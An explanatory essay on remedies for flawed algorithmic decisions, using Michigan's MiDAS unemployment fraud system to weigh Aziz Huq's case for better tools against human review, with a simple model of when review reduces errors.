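# Remedies for flawed algorithmic decisions: a more accurate tool or a human review

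## What can go wrong with an algorithmic decision, and what remedies are there?

An algorithmic tool is a computer system that makes a decision about a person, or produces a score or recommendation that an official or employer uses to make one. Welfare agencies use these tools to check claims, companies use them to rank job applicants, and courts use them to estimate the risk of releasing a defendant. The person the decision is about, called the decision subject, may face two kinds of error: a wrongful denial, which refuses someone who qualifies, and a wrongful grant, which approves someone who does not.

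People who decide such cases by hand make both errors too, so the tool's mistakes alone are weak evidence against using it. The argument is over how to remedy them. An agency can repair the tool so that it errs less often, or have a person reopen the case and listen to the decision subject. It can do both, but its money and staff are limited, and each remedy catches mistakes that the other misses.

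### The MiDAS case

One well-documented failure involved the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), a $47 million computer system that the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using in October 2013. Its tasks included detecting and penalising fraud by people who claimed unemployment benefits. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how it worked in *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, a 2020 ruling in a lawsuit by five former claimants.

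MiDAS compared the weeks in which a person drew benefits with the wages that employers had reported. If the two seemed to overlap, it flagged the claim and sent a questionnaire, either by post or as a message in the claimant's online account. Online claimants got a generic email that did not mention fraud. The form asked whether the claimant had intentionally given false information, and then why the claimant had expected to be eligible, with a list of answers to choose from. If-then rules, known as logic trees, then determined whether the claimant had committed fraud. The program made a finding of fraud if the claimant did not reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post. It also did so if the claimant chose any of three answers on the list, including "I needed the money", even if the claimant had just denied any intent to deceive. Michigan law counts a false statement as fraud only if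 it is intentional, and the program could not test for intent.

The penalty was two or four times the overpayment, depending on its size, with interest at 1% a month. If a claimant did not pay, the agency took the money from tax refunds and wages. Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the five who sued, was told to repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty. MiDAS searched claims up to six years old, so questionnaires went to people who had long since stopped drawing benefits, sometimes at old addresses. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the state's fund of penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. A contractor had recommended the automation partly to change an agency culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought doing so was too harsh on claimants.

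A false fraud finding is a kind of wrongful denial, since it takes back money, adds a penalty and blocks future benefits. MiDAS also made wrongful grants, some of which led to false fraud findings. A Detroit Free Press investigation, reprinted as Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, describes the case of Gregory Saltzman, who forgot or failed to register for work when opening a new claim in October 2013. The system paid Saltzman until February 2014 anyway. The agency then accused Saltzman of fraud for taking the money, but a judge threw out the accusation.

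In August 2015 the agency stopped using MiDAS to decide fraud cases and gave those decisions to trained staff. It kept using MiDAS for everything else.

### Where the error rates come from

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, reported in Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* that roughly 85% of 40,195 automated fraud findings were false, and that people working with the system had a false-fraud rate of about 44%. News reports and politicians more often cite 93%. All three figures come from different stages of the agency's own re-examination of its old cases, not from an independent audit.

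By late 2016, partway through its review, the agency had re-examined 22,427 cases that the computer had decided alone and overturned 20,965 of them, or 93%, according to the Associated Press (2017). The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gave the final count the following August. By then reviewers had covered 62,784 cases in which the claimant had never appealed. They reversed 85% of the 40,195 cases that the computer had decided alone, and 44% of the 22,589 that it had opened and then referred to an investigator. The 93% and 85% figures therefore describe the same sort of decision at different stages of the review. If the final total includes the first batch, reviewers must have reversed about 74% of the remaining 17,768 automated cases, which lowered the overall rate.

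An independent audit produced a figure, 92%, that is easy to confuse with the 93%. The Michigan Office of the Auditor General's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) and Claimant Services* (2018) lists two audits, from February and April 2016. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reported from the February audit that judges had upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that claimants appealed. The other 92% includes cases that judges dismissed, modified or sent back to the agency, as well as those they reversed. It also covers only people who appealed, who are unlikely to be typical. The agency also did badly in appeals that had nothing to do with fraud, where judges sided with it 21% of the time.

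The reversed fraud findings were also "false" in different senses. According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, the claimant in most of these cases had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat. In other cases, reviewers reversed the finding because there was too little evidence to support any conclusion. They overturned every fraud finding that rested on an unanswered questionnaire, and some of those claimants may well have been dishonest. Subtracting the 85% from 100% also doesn't give the tool's accuracy, the share of all its decisions that were correct, because the review covered only cases that ended in an allegation of fraud. An accuracy figure would also have to count the claims that MiDAS let through, rightly or wrongly.

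The evidence does not support crediting the staff with the difference between 85 and 44. Nobody assigned cases to investigators at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The staffed cases also involved contact with the claimant, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), so staff could have had information the program lacked. But the U.S. District Court found that staff who decided fraud cases applied the same logic trees as the computer.

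Even the two groups are hard to tell apart. The agency once estimated that only about 14.8% of its fraud findings might count as "auto-adjudicated" as claimants' lawyers defined the term, yet the final review attributed 64% of its cases to the computer. In the case of Hyon Pak, another of the five who sued, an employee entered some old questionnaire answers and opened the file, and about four hours later the system closed it in an automatic batch. A different employee testified to seeing no sign of automation in the case.

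The 44% figure shows that adding staff to the process still left many bad findings in place. It is weak evidence about human review in the stricter sense, because Michigan's investigators mostly worked inside the process that produced the errors. In stricter review, a person with power to change the result reconsiders a decision after the tool has produced it.

### Five kinds of flaw

About halfway through the review of the staffed cases, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributed 72% of the reversals in those cases to wage averaging. When an employer reported a worker's pay for a whole quarter without a weekly breakdown, the agency spread it evenly over the 13 weeks. Suppose someone earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses the job, and properly claims benefits for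 the other eight. Averaging gives that person $500 of income in every week, so all eight benefit weeks look like concealed work. The rule is at fault here, since the data are correct and the tool works as its designers intended. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

Other flaws lie in the data. A tool may rely on a wrong record. Huq's 2020 law review article *A Right to a Human Decision* retells the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. A tool may also lack a fact that would have changed the result. Nathan Gazza of Marquette faxed a form to the Michigan agency, which stored it in a filing system that MiDAS could not read, and a fraud finding followed.

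A badly chosen target is harder to notice. The tool predicts its target well enough, but the decision should be based on something else. Huq gives the example of an employer that has no good measure of job performance but evaluates staff by machine anyway. Huq thinks the employer should stop evaluating them this way.

Finally, a tool's errors may fall mostly on one group. When the COVID-19 pandemic halted school examinations in 2020, British authorities used a statistical method to set A-level grades, which decide university places, and critics alleged racial bias. Huq supposes that the method favoured wealthier schools, in which case pupils elsewhere would bear most of the wrongful denials, whatever the overall error rate.

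A person who reviews one file can catch some of these errors, as someone did by checking Taylor's wrong record. A reviewer can consider a missing fact only if it reaches them, and usually the decision subject has to supply it. In Michigan's staffed cases, 15% of the reversals came after the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. Another 7.5% were based on information that had arrived after the original decision and was already on file.

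A faulty rule is not always noticeable in a single file. The notice to Khadija Cole, a third claimant in the lawsuit, listed her wages as exactly $733.45 for every week from early April to late June 2014, which might make an alert reader suspicious. (Cole later admitted fraud in a settlement with the agency, so her case shows little more than what averaging looks like on paper.) But a reviewer who applies the same rule will confirm the same result, and it took a count across thousands of files to show that one rule was behind 72% of the reversals.

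A single file is almost no use for detecting a bad target or a skewed distribution of errors. Each score can correctly measure the wrong quantity, and each lowered grade can look defensible until someone compares pupils at different schools. These patterns are visible only in aggregate data, and to identify a bad target someone must also decide what the tool should have been measuring. Conversely, an auditor who studies error rates could rate a tool as excellent while Taylor's record stayed wrong, because one person's file barely changes the average.

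### The remedies

An individual remedy reopens one person's case, while a systemic remedy changes the tool, or how an agency uses it, for everyone. Michigan eventually tried both, along with compensation.

Appeals corrected cases for people who filed them, and the mass review corrected cases for those who did not. The agency then began refunding more than $20.8 million. The refunds came years late for people whose wages it had garnished or who had gone through bankruptcy.

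Repairing the tool can mean using better data, changing the rule, retraining on new examples, or auditing it regularly. A repair that reduces wrongful denials may allow more wrongful grants, which also cost money. Michigan Public's *Final UIA audit finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties* (2023) reported that the same agency paid over $245 million on ineligible claims between January 2020 and October 2022. Those payments came during the pandemic, and nothing in the report links them to the end of automated fraud findings, but they illustrate why an agency has a legitimate need to detect fraud.

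Withdrawal takes the tool out of use, wholly or for one task. Michigan withdrew MiDAS from fraud decisions in 2015 and has been slow to replace the rest. Julia Dale (2023), director of the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, told the Auditor General that a $78 million successor was under way, and the agency's *MiUI Unemployment Update* scheduled the new system's benefits functions for later in 2026. Withdrawal can also make decisions worse. In 2018, under pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, gave up a machine-learning tool that located defective water pipes and went back to human judgment. According to Huq, the pipes that people chose were defective far less often.

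Compensation pays for harm that a corrected record does not undo. In the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), claimants sought damages for violations of their constitutional right to due process, and the court ruled 4–3 in their favour. It held that such damages are available where state law offers no other remedy, as Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) reported. A $20 million settlement followed, and the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) announced its final approval more than eight years after the automated findings had stopped. WXYZ's *3,000 Michiganders will finally be reimbursed after wrongfully accused of unemployment fraud* reported that 3,206 people qualified. Together they got back about $5.2 million in seized money. Each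 also received an equal share of a further $3 million, and some received an extra award for hardship.

Cahoo and three others, who had sued in federal court, fared worse against the two agency supervisors still in their case. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute* (2023), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit held that both supervisors were immune because no earlier case had clearly established that the agency's forms and appeal steps were inadequate. The court did not decide whether the forms and steps were in fact inadequate.

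### A human decision, and a hearing

Many people who object to decisions like these ask for a human to be involved, which can mean several things. *The right to human decision*, a 2026 paper, distinguishes three rights: to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, to opt out of automation and have a human decide instead, and to have machines excluded from certain kinds of decision altogether.

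An appeal leaves the tool running and helps only those who learn of the decision in time. In Michigan the deadline was 30 days, and several claimants said they first heard of the fraud finding when a tax refund disappeared. An opt-out applies before the decision, so it depends on people knowing that a tool is about to be used on them. Huq reads Article 22 of the European Union's data protection regulation as an opt-out. Excluding the tool from a type of decision protects everyone without anybody having to ask, but loses whatever the tool did well. Michigan adopted a version of this in 2015, when it reserved fraud findings for staff while MiDAS continued to flag claims. Huq rejects a general right to a human decision, but would still exclude machines from morally charged judgments and from decisions where nothing measurable tracks the quality at issue.

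None of these rights guarantees participation, which is the decision subject's chance to give evidence and reasons before or after the decision. Participation and human review can also occur separately. In Michigan's mass review, staff reopened the files of people who had not appealed, largely without their participation. If the employer had provided no weekly figures, staff could reverse a finding that rested on averaged wages without hearing from the claimant. The questionnaires invited claimants to add a statement and evidence, as the Sixth Circuit noted, but in many cases the program then ran its logic trees overnight and issued the result with no person deciding. Claimants who missed the questionnaire and the deadline got neither participation nor human review. A hearing before an administrative law judge provided both. At Robert Kester's hearing in 2014, the agency's own representative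 conceded that Kester, a landscaping worker, had committed no fraud.

People can also participate in decisions about the tool itself, such as whether to adopt it, what it should predict, and how its forms should be worded. Flint residents did this when they pressed the city to drop its pipe-finding tool. Dale described a milder form, in which the Michigan agency worked with Civilla, a Detroit nonprofit, to make its system less confusing for workers and businesses. Such participation might have stopped wage averaging before it affected anyone, but it would not have helped Gazza, whose problem was a single unread fax.

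Huq concludes that people are owed "a right to a well-calibrated machine decision", meaning a tool with sound data and performance that also respects due process, privacy and equality. Many of the people MiDAS accused would probably have settled for that, had it existed in 2013. Whether it would have been enough depends on whether someone wronged by an algorithmic tool has a claim to a more accurate tool, to a person who will reopen the case and listen, or to both. It also depends on whether the claim to be heard survives if listening does not make the decisions any more accurate.

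## Why might a better tool be owed instead of a human review?

Huq begins the argument for a better tool with a case that seems to call for a human reviewer. Catherine Taylor, whose story Huq takes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, lost housing assistance because of a faulty background check. The check listed Chantel Taylor, a convicted felon born on the same day, as a possible alias. It also included the record of a different Catherine Taylor, who had convictions in Illinois for theft, forgery and drug possession.

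One housing official went through the file with Taylor. The official crossed out Chantel as implausible, then noticed that the woman in Illinois had the name Troy tattooed on her ankle. The official checked Taylor's ankle, found no such tattoo, and crossed out the Illinois convictions too.

Huq concludes that everyone in Taylor's position should get a better background check, though many people would say they should get an official like that. Huq's argument has several premises, and some are much stronger than others.

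### A flawed system or a wrong case

People choose what every tool of this kind predicts, select and label its data, and keep it running. Almost any tool would therefore satisfy a right to "some human involvement", so Huq takes the right to mean human judgment after the tool has classified someone. The argument covers only state decisions that officials make in large numbers and with plenty of past data, such as those on welfare claims and bail.

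The first premise is that a mistaken decision is not, by itself, a legal or moral wrong. Criminal courts convict on proof beyond reasonable doubt, which means society accepts some wrongful convictions. The US Supreme Court has never settled whether a prisoner has a federal right to relief simply for being innocent. On this reading, the Constitution requires a procedure that keeps the risk of error acceptably low across all cases. Huq therefore thinks the main question is whether a flawed system classified Taylor, whatever happened in her case.

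The comparison with criminal trials is limited. The reasonable doubt standard lets a state run a procedure that will convict some innocent people it cannot identify. That doesn't mean the state may ignore an innocent person it can identify, and courts that apply the standard also hear appeals. Once an official can see that Taylor's ankle doesn't match the record, her case is no longer an unknown error in the total. Huq can reply that looking into cases costs money and that the officials who look will make mistakes of their own. That may be true, but then the argument depends mostly on the later premises, about what review costs and how well it works.

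Taylor might well pass Huq's test anyway. At least ten other companies held inaccurate reports about her, and she had already lost out on a job at the Red Cross because of a false drug charge in one background report. A check that merges people because they share a surname and a birthday looks like a flawed system. So under Huq's approach, Taylor would have a good complaint, but the remedy would be a better tool instead of a human review. The official fixed one file in one office but didn't change the matching method. Repairing the method would have helped many people with common names, though probably not in time for Taylor's application.

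### Errors that reviewers add

A reviewer who can overturn wrong results can also overturn right ones. If the tool was more accurate than the reviewer, review may increase the total number of errors. Huq calls this "undue process", a phrase borrowed from the legal scholar Adam Samaha. It means an extra procedural step that leaves the people it should protect worse off.

The evidence for this premise comes largely from studies in which probation officers and other professionals overrode scores that predicted reoffending, and usually made the predictions worse. Taylor's official had a different task, which was to compare a written record with the person it was supposed to describe. Someone who is bad at predicting who will commit another crime can still be good at noticing a missing tattoo. The premise therefore has decent support for risk scores, but much less for mistakes of identity or record-keeping.

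Huq also points to federal sentencing. The federal guidelines worked like a simple algorithm, turning facts about the crime and the offender into a range of sentences. In 2005 the Supreme Court made them advisory. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew as well.

These results are worrying, but they don't measure error, because nobody has a list of correct sentences to compare them with. Huq concedes in a footnote that calling a disparity unwarranted requires some idea of why we punish. The judges had also regained discretion over every sentence, which is a much bigger change than adding an appeal for defendants who contest their results.

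### Who would appeal

A cheaper design would let people appeal only if the tool had refused them, and perhaps only if they had narrowly missed the cut-off. Huq objects that people with weak claims would still appeal. Money and education may also be better predictors of who appeals than the merit of the claim. A reviewer who can't tell weak claims from strong ones will approve some weak ones by mistake. As a result, a benefit can go to someone who doesn't qualify instead of someone in need, or a released defendant can commit a violent crime.

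Economists call this a pooling equilibrium, in which honest and dishonest claimants present themselves in the same way, so the reviewer learns little from what they say. How bad the problem gets depends on what a claimant has to show. In a system like Michigan's, where fraud requires intent, it is easy to say "I didn't mean to deceive anyone" and hard to check. Someone with a criminal record would find it much harder to prove that the record belongs to another person. When good evidence is easy for honest people to produce and hard for dishonest ones, the reviewer can tell the two groups apart. An agency could ask for documents where they exist and be more cautious where they don't.

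An appeal limited to people near the cut-off would probably not have helped Taylor. Her file contained two other women's convictions, which might have put her far over any cut-off and left her without an appeal. Limiting appeals to near misses makes sense when predictions are doubtful, but when records are wrong it can exclude the people with the worst errors, since a worse mix-up puts a person further from the cut-off.

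### Fixed rules, missing facts and delayed repairs

Reasons can change a decision only if they are relevant. A law that sets a speed limit of 50 miles per hour makes only the driver's speed relevant, while a law that says "drive reasonably" doesn't specify which facts count. Huq argues that many benefit and parole decisions resemble the speed limit because the law has already fixed which facts count, so new reasons change nothing. Even a vague standard tends to become a set of informal rules after officials have applied it thousands of times.

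This is a good answer to someone who wants an exception, but a weak one to someone who says the facts are wrong. A speed limit makes only your speed relevant, but you can still argue that the camera photographed another car. Taylor accepted that convictions mattered but disputed whose they were. Huq grants that bad records in an otherwise accurate database can cause wrongful denials, and that agencies may have financial reasons not to correct them.

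If the tool lacks a relevant fact, Huq says, its designers should improve the data or add the fact to the inputs. Everyone the fact applies to would then get the right result without having to ask. This works well for facts that come up often. For example, a background check could compare more identifying details before it merges two records, which would benefit thousands of people.

Improving the tool helps less when the facts of a case are unusual. A tool that learns from past cases needs a reasonable number of similar ones, and some circumstances are too rare to provide them. Huq would keep machines out of areas with too little data, but a tool with plenty of data overall can still have almost none about people in an odd situation. Sometimes the tool is missing a single fact rather than a whole type of information. Nathan Gazza's problem in Michigan was one fax that the system couldn't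 read. Better document handling might have prevented it, but adding another input to the fraud rules would not have.

Huq's last objection is that fixing cases one at a time can keep a bad tool in service. Time that staff spend on appeals can't go to testing the tool, which is more likely to produce a repair that helps everyone. This is plausible, but Huq supports it with reasoning and gives no case where it happened.

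Michigan's experience gives some support to both sides. Judges threw out individual fraud findings while MiDAS went on producing new ones, which is the pattern Huq worries about. But the agency later re-examined files and recorded why each finding was wrong, and so discovered how much damage wage averaging had done. Huq allows that individual review, alongside audits, might help diagnose problems in a system. If so, the two remedies do not always compete for the same money, because some of what is spent on reviewing cases also pays for finding out what to repair.

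### The right to a well-calibrated machine decision

Huq tentatively proposes "a right to a well-calibrated machine decision" in place of human review. At a minimum, the tool must not rely on flawed training data and must meet common industry performance standards. Huq says more research is needed on what due process, privacy and equality add to these requirements.

Huq's essay in Psyche suggests how this might work. An auditor or ombudsman (an official who investigates complaints about an institution) would examine the tool's overall performance, including whether its design produces a high error rate and whether the errors fall mostly on vulnerable groups. The designer would have to justify its choices in light of the best available technology. Huq prefers this to individual lawsuits because the people who complain are not representative of everyone a tool has harmed.

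Huq's writings give the courts different roles. The 2020 article describes the right as "justiciable", meaning that a court could enforce it. Its companion, *Constitutional Rights in the Machine-Learning State*, recommends regulation in advance and group lawsuits afterwards. *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026) argues that replacing many human decision-makers with one algorithm makes it easier to sue together, because everyone can point to the same failure, but that AI can also make it harder by letting an organisation treat each person differently. In the MiDAS litigation, a federal judge refused to certify a class in 2020, while the case in the state courts ended in a class settlement.

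#### Who decides that a tool is good enough?

"Industry standards" would leave part of the answer to the companies that sell the tools. That is a problem if the whole industry does poor work, as the many inaccurate reports about Taylor suggest it might. An independent auditor could be stricter, but can't determine the right standard by measurement alone. Huq cites mathematical proofs that common measures of false positives can't all be equal across groups at once, so someone has to choose which inequality to accept.

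*The Litigation Solution* uses a similar difficulty to argue against rules about how AI systems are designed. It argues that nobody can define bias objectively in advance without giving up some accuracy, privacy or innovation, so courts should deal with discrimination instead. Judges would then have to make the same choice, usually after the tool has harmed someone. Cary Coglianese, a law professor who endorses much of Huq's argument in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, would rather have agencies test tools before using them and audit them repeatedly. This catches problems earlier, but someone still has to tell the auditors what counts as passing.

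#### Better than what?

Suppose, using made-up numbers, officials wrongly refuse 12 out of every 100 people who qualify for a benefit. The agency's tool wrongly refuses 9, as do most tools on the market, and the best one refuses 5. The agency's tool does better than the officials and meets the industry standard, but the agency would have to explain why it isn't using the best tool, which would wrongly refuse 4 fewer of every 100 qualified people.

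Huq uses all three comparisons in different places, and they can give different answers. The Regulatory Review mostly compares machines with people as they actually perform. This is a fair way to decide whether to automate, but it is a low standard if the people perform badly. A tool could have a lower reversal rate than the 44% in Michigan's staffed cases and still falsely accuse a huge number of people. The best available tool is a more demanding benchmark, but it keeps changing, and a state can't buy a new system every time a better one comes out, so some allowance for cost seems unavoidable.

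An adequate tool might also not exist. Huq writes in Psyche that the real question about MiDAS is whether any cost-effective system can catch fraud without accusing many honest people. If none can, a right to the best available tool would do little to protect those people, and the agency should probably stop automating the decision.

#### What happens in the meantime?

*When your criminal past isn't yours* (Robertson, 2011) describes the case of Kathleen Casey, who had been out of work for two years and was close to losing her apartment. A Boston drugstore offered her a pharmacy job at $11 an hour, subject to a background check. Because of a clerical error, the check falsely matched her to a 14-count indictment. She lost the job offer and ended up on the streets. The Greenlining Institute, an advocacy group, describes how a landlord in Connecticut refused the Arroyo family after an automated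 check. The leasing agent wouldn't explain the refusal, and lawyers later found that the landlord didn't know the reason either.

These were private decisions, which Huq's 2020 article leaves aside, but an agency can make the same mistakes. Repairing the tool the following year would not have helped Casey pay the rent. Huq ends the article by describing the tool that people are owed, but does not say what someone should get if they have already been refused because of a worse one.

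Huq could fill this gap without giving up much of the argument. An agency that repairs a tool could be required to rerun the old cases and pay what it owes, without anyone having to appeal. Michigan's mass review did roughly this, but years late. For shorter delays, the agency could keep paying a benefit until it has checked a disputed record. Some people would wrongly receive benefits, but the agency would have a reason to check quickly. Neither remedy helps much when someone has lost an apartment to another tenant.

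### Where Huq would keep machines out

A machine needs a measurable target, and Huq mentions critics who say that teacher evaluation and the prediction of violence both lack one. It also needs enough past data. The machine-learning tools of 2020 were also poor at identifying causes. In a study of hip replacements, for example, a tool could predict which patients would live long enough to benefit from surgery, but not how much the surgery would improve each patient's life. Doctors could therefore use it to rule some patients out, but not to rank the rest.

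A less obvious limit concerns evidence. If a laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time, you have good grounds to believe the screen is blue without looking. A friend who walks past and sees that it is blue also has good grounds, but only your friend's belief depends on the screen's actual colour at that moment. Huq, drawing on work by several philosophers, argues that this difference matters when the state punishes people to deter them. If a penalty rests on general statistics, people may get it whatever they do, so they have less reason to behave well.

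Huq treats this as a narrow exception because most government uses of machine learning are predictions. But MiDAS made findings about the past, and the exception fits its wage averaging rather well. Averaging gave each week the same wage figure whether or not the claimant had worked that week, so someone who stopped claiming as soon as they found work could look just like someone who kept claiming after finding work.

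Finally, Huq excludes decisions that involve moral judgment, arguing that machines can't make them now and won't in the foreseeable future. Huq says explicitly that the limits come from technical constraints and not from moral principles, so the exclusion could become outdated. Coglianese notes in The Regulatory Review that ChatGPT passed the bar exam in 2023, though he still expects machines to do worse than people at fundamental choices of value. If machines stop doing worse, Huq's reason for the exclusion will no longer hold. People who still want a human judge would then need a moral argument, and Huq rejects the main ones.

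### A duty to automate

Orly Lobel (2024), a law professor at the University of San Diego, goes further than Huq. In *Automation Rights*, she argues that where AI outperforms humans, people should have a right to demand it and institutions should have a duty to use it. She argues that the law should even prohibit human intervention in some circumstances. Lobel thinks lawmakers judge AI by its failures without comparing it with people doing the same task. She would compare the two on performance, reach, opacity, how easily we can detect their failures, how well they improve, and who is liable when they go wrong.

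Aviation already has a rule of this kind, which lets aircraft fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is flying. Lobel also cites a proposal by Colleen Chien to automate the clearing of criminal records, so that the state does the work instead of the person with the record. This example is closer to Taylor's problem, and it shows an advantage of automation, since people who would never file an appeal also benefit.

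It is hard to prove that a tool does better. An altimeter shows fairly quickly whether an autopilot is holding its height, but nothing similar shows who really qualified for a benefit. Michigan learned how often MiDAS was wrong only after staff went back through the files. So people would have to do a lot of careful checking, at least on a sample of cases, before anyone could say that a duty to automate welfare decisions applied. In a post for an Oxford law blog, Lobel (2024) sets a fairly high bar for a mandate to automate, which would cover areas in which AI "consistently outperforms humans".

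Even a tool that meets this standard will make some mistakes, and a ban on human intervention would stop anyone from fixing them. Taylor's background check could have been right about nearly everyone else. There may be good reasons to keep a tired truck driver from taking the wheel, but they don't easily apply to an official who has an afternoon to check a name.

Lobel also opposes a general right to know that an AI made a decision, because disclosure can make people distrust a good system. Without such a right, individual appeals would be harder, since people would have less idea what to look for. This would affect Huq's proposal less, because an auditor can inspect a tool whether or not the people subject to it know about it. Huq doesn't endorse a duty to automate, and says that many of the tools governments now use are "highly flawed".

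### Is the demand for a human just a bias?

In *The Law of AI for Good* (2023), Lobel proposed a right to automated decision-making and warned that requiring a human to have the final say could reinforce irrational fears of AI. Sunstein and Gaffe's *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2024) examines where such fears come from. Researchers use "algorithm aversion" to describe people's preference for a human decision-maker even though algorithms generally do better. But some also use the term when nobody knows which is better, or when the human is. Sunstein and Gaffe think the preference looks like a mistake only in the first case, so you can't dismiss the demand for human review as a mistake until you know how well the tool performs.

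One cause of aversion to algorithms is that people forgive human errors more easily. They go back to a doctor who got a diagnosis wrong, but give up on an algorithm after one bad answer. Sunstein and Gaffe treat this as an obstacle to using better tools, and often it is. But it can also be sensible, because a single mistake can be better evidence about a machine's next decision than about a person's. If a clerk misreads your file, the next person's file may be fine. When MiDAS averaged one person's wages, it was going to do the same to everyone whose employer reported pay the same way.

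Another cause of resistance to algorithms is that people like to make some choices themselves, such as how to plan a vacation. This explains little about welfare or bail, where an official would decide if the algorithm didn't. A third cause, moral discomfort, fits these cases better. Sunstein and Gaffe suggest that people may resist algorithms most when the stakes are highest, such as in decisions about jail or serious illness. If algorithms really are better at those decisions, people die or lose their liberty because of this resistance.

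They suggest showing people strong data on how well the algorithm performs. Choosing between repair and review, though, requires data that compare the tool alone with the same tool plus a reviewer, counting both the mistakes the reviewer fixes and the ones the reviewer adds. Comparing the algorithm with an unaided human isn't enough for that choice.

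## When does human review reduce errors?

Suppose an agency has someone review a batch of decisions its tool has made. The reviewer will correct some wrong decisions and overturn some right ones. Whether the total number of errors falls depends on three numbers: the share of the batch that is wrong (*e*), the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong decision (*c*), and the chance that the reviewer overturns a right one (*f*).

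### The break-even ratio

For each case in the batch, review removes *e* · *c* errors on average, because a share *e* of the decisions are wrong and the reviewer fixes a fraction *c* of those. It adds (1 − *e*) · *f* errors, because the other decisions are right and the reviewer spoils a fraction *f* of them. The net reduction per case is therefore

*e* · *c* − (1 − *e*) · *f*

which is above zero only if

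*c* / *f* > (1 − *e*) / *e*

The right-hand side is the number of right decisions in the batch for every wrong one. If 5% of the decisions are wrong, that number is 19, so the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to correct a wrong decision as to overturn a right one. If 20% are wrong, the ratio only has to exceed 4. At 85%, the share of MiDAS's automated fraud findings that Michigan's staff reversed, it only has to exceed about 0.18.

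A reviewer who corrects half of the wrong decisions (*c* = 0.5) and overturns a fifth of the right ones (*f* = 0.2) can reduce or increase errors, depending on how many decisions are wrong. If 85 of 100 decisions are wrong, the reviewer corrects 42.5 on average and overturns 3 right ones, so errors fall from 85 to 45.5. If only 5 are wrong, the same reviewer corrects 2.5 and overturns 19 right ones, so errors rise from 5 to 21.5. Errors rise in the second case because there are few wrong decisions to correct and many right ones to overturn. Review leaves the number of errors unchanged when the initial error rate *e* equals *f* / (*c* + *f*), which is about 29% for this reviewer.

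So Huq's worry about "undue process" is most serious when the tool is good, and least serious for a tool like MiDAS. Repairing a tool also makes its reviewers less useful, even if they don't change. The reviewers may also perform worse, because the errors that remain after a repair can be the harder ones to catch. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) found that stricter face recognition settings produced fewer false matches, but people had more trouble catching those that remained.

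### What an agency would have to measure

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derived the same condition for AI models that revise answers, where every case is easy to check. In one test, a model answered 500 arithmetic problems and then solved them again after seeing another model's work. It corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but replaced 114 of its 419 right answers with wrong ones, so its accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. When the models swapped roles, the second model's accuracy rose from 35% to 85%. The same calculation applies to human review, although these rates don't measure how human reviewers perform.

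Reitich also shows that the number of right answers before and after a review isn't enough to tell how many errors the review corrected and how many it introduced. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, the model GPT-4 had 191 of 200 answers right before it reviewed them and 183 afterwards. It might have corrected none of its nine wrong answers and made eight right ones wrong, or corrected all nine and made 17 right ones wrong. Finding out requires following each answer through the review.

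An agency's reversal rate has a similar problem, because it counts good and bad reversals together. If staff reverse 25% of the decisions they review, they might be perfect reviewers of a tool that is wrong a quarter of the time. But the mediocre reviewer described above would also reverse 25% of a batch in which one decision in six was wrong, and two-thirds of those reversals would be mistakes. To tell these situations apart, the agency needs a sample of cases for which someone has carefully established the right answer by other means.

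### An example with appeals

Appeals change the calculation because the people who appeal aren't a random sample. In this invented example, an agency's tool refuses 10,000 people, 500 of them wrongly. Among the wrongly refused, 20% appeal (100 people), compared with only 2% of the 9,500 rightly refused (190 people). The reviewer corrects a wrongful refusal 60% of the time and overturns a rightful one 10% of the time.

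The 290 appeals therefore correct 60 wrongful denials and create 19 wrongful grants. That leaves 459 errors instead of 500. The table compares this with a repair that prevents 100 of the wrongful denials and changes nothing else.

| Remedy | Wrongful denials left | Wrongful grants created | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Appeals | 440 | 19 | 459 |
| Review of every denial | 200 | 950 | 1,150 |
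| Repair | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Repair, then appeals | 352 | 19 | 371 |

The same reviewer reduces errors when hearing appeals but more than doubles them when reviewing every denial. This reviewer's ratio of *c* to *f* is 6. Reviewing every denial requires a ratio of 19 to avoid adding errors, because only 5% of denials are wrong. About 34% of appealed denials are wrong, so a ratio of 1.9 is enough for appeals.

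The result holds only if few people who were rightly denied appeal. If more than about 6.3% of them did, the reviewer would create more errors than they fixed. Huq is concerned that people with weak claims will appeal anyway. An agency could check a sample of appeals to estimate whether the share who do exceeds this threshold.

Of the 500 people the tool wrongly denied, 400 never appeal. Even a perfect reviewer would therefore correct only 100 of the errors, no more than a repair that fixes a fifth of the tool's wrongful denials. This supports Huq's suggestion that the people affected may be "too erratic and uncertain a safeguard" compared with regular audits.

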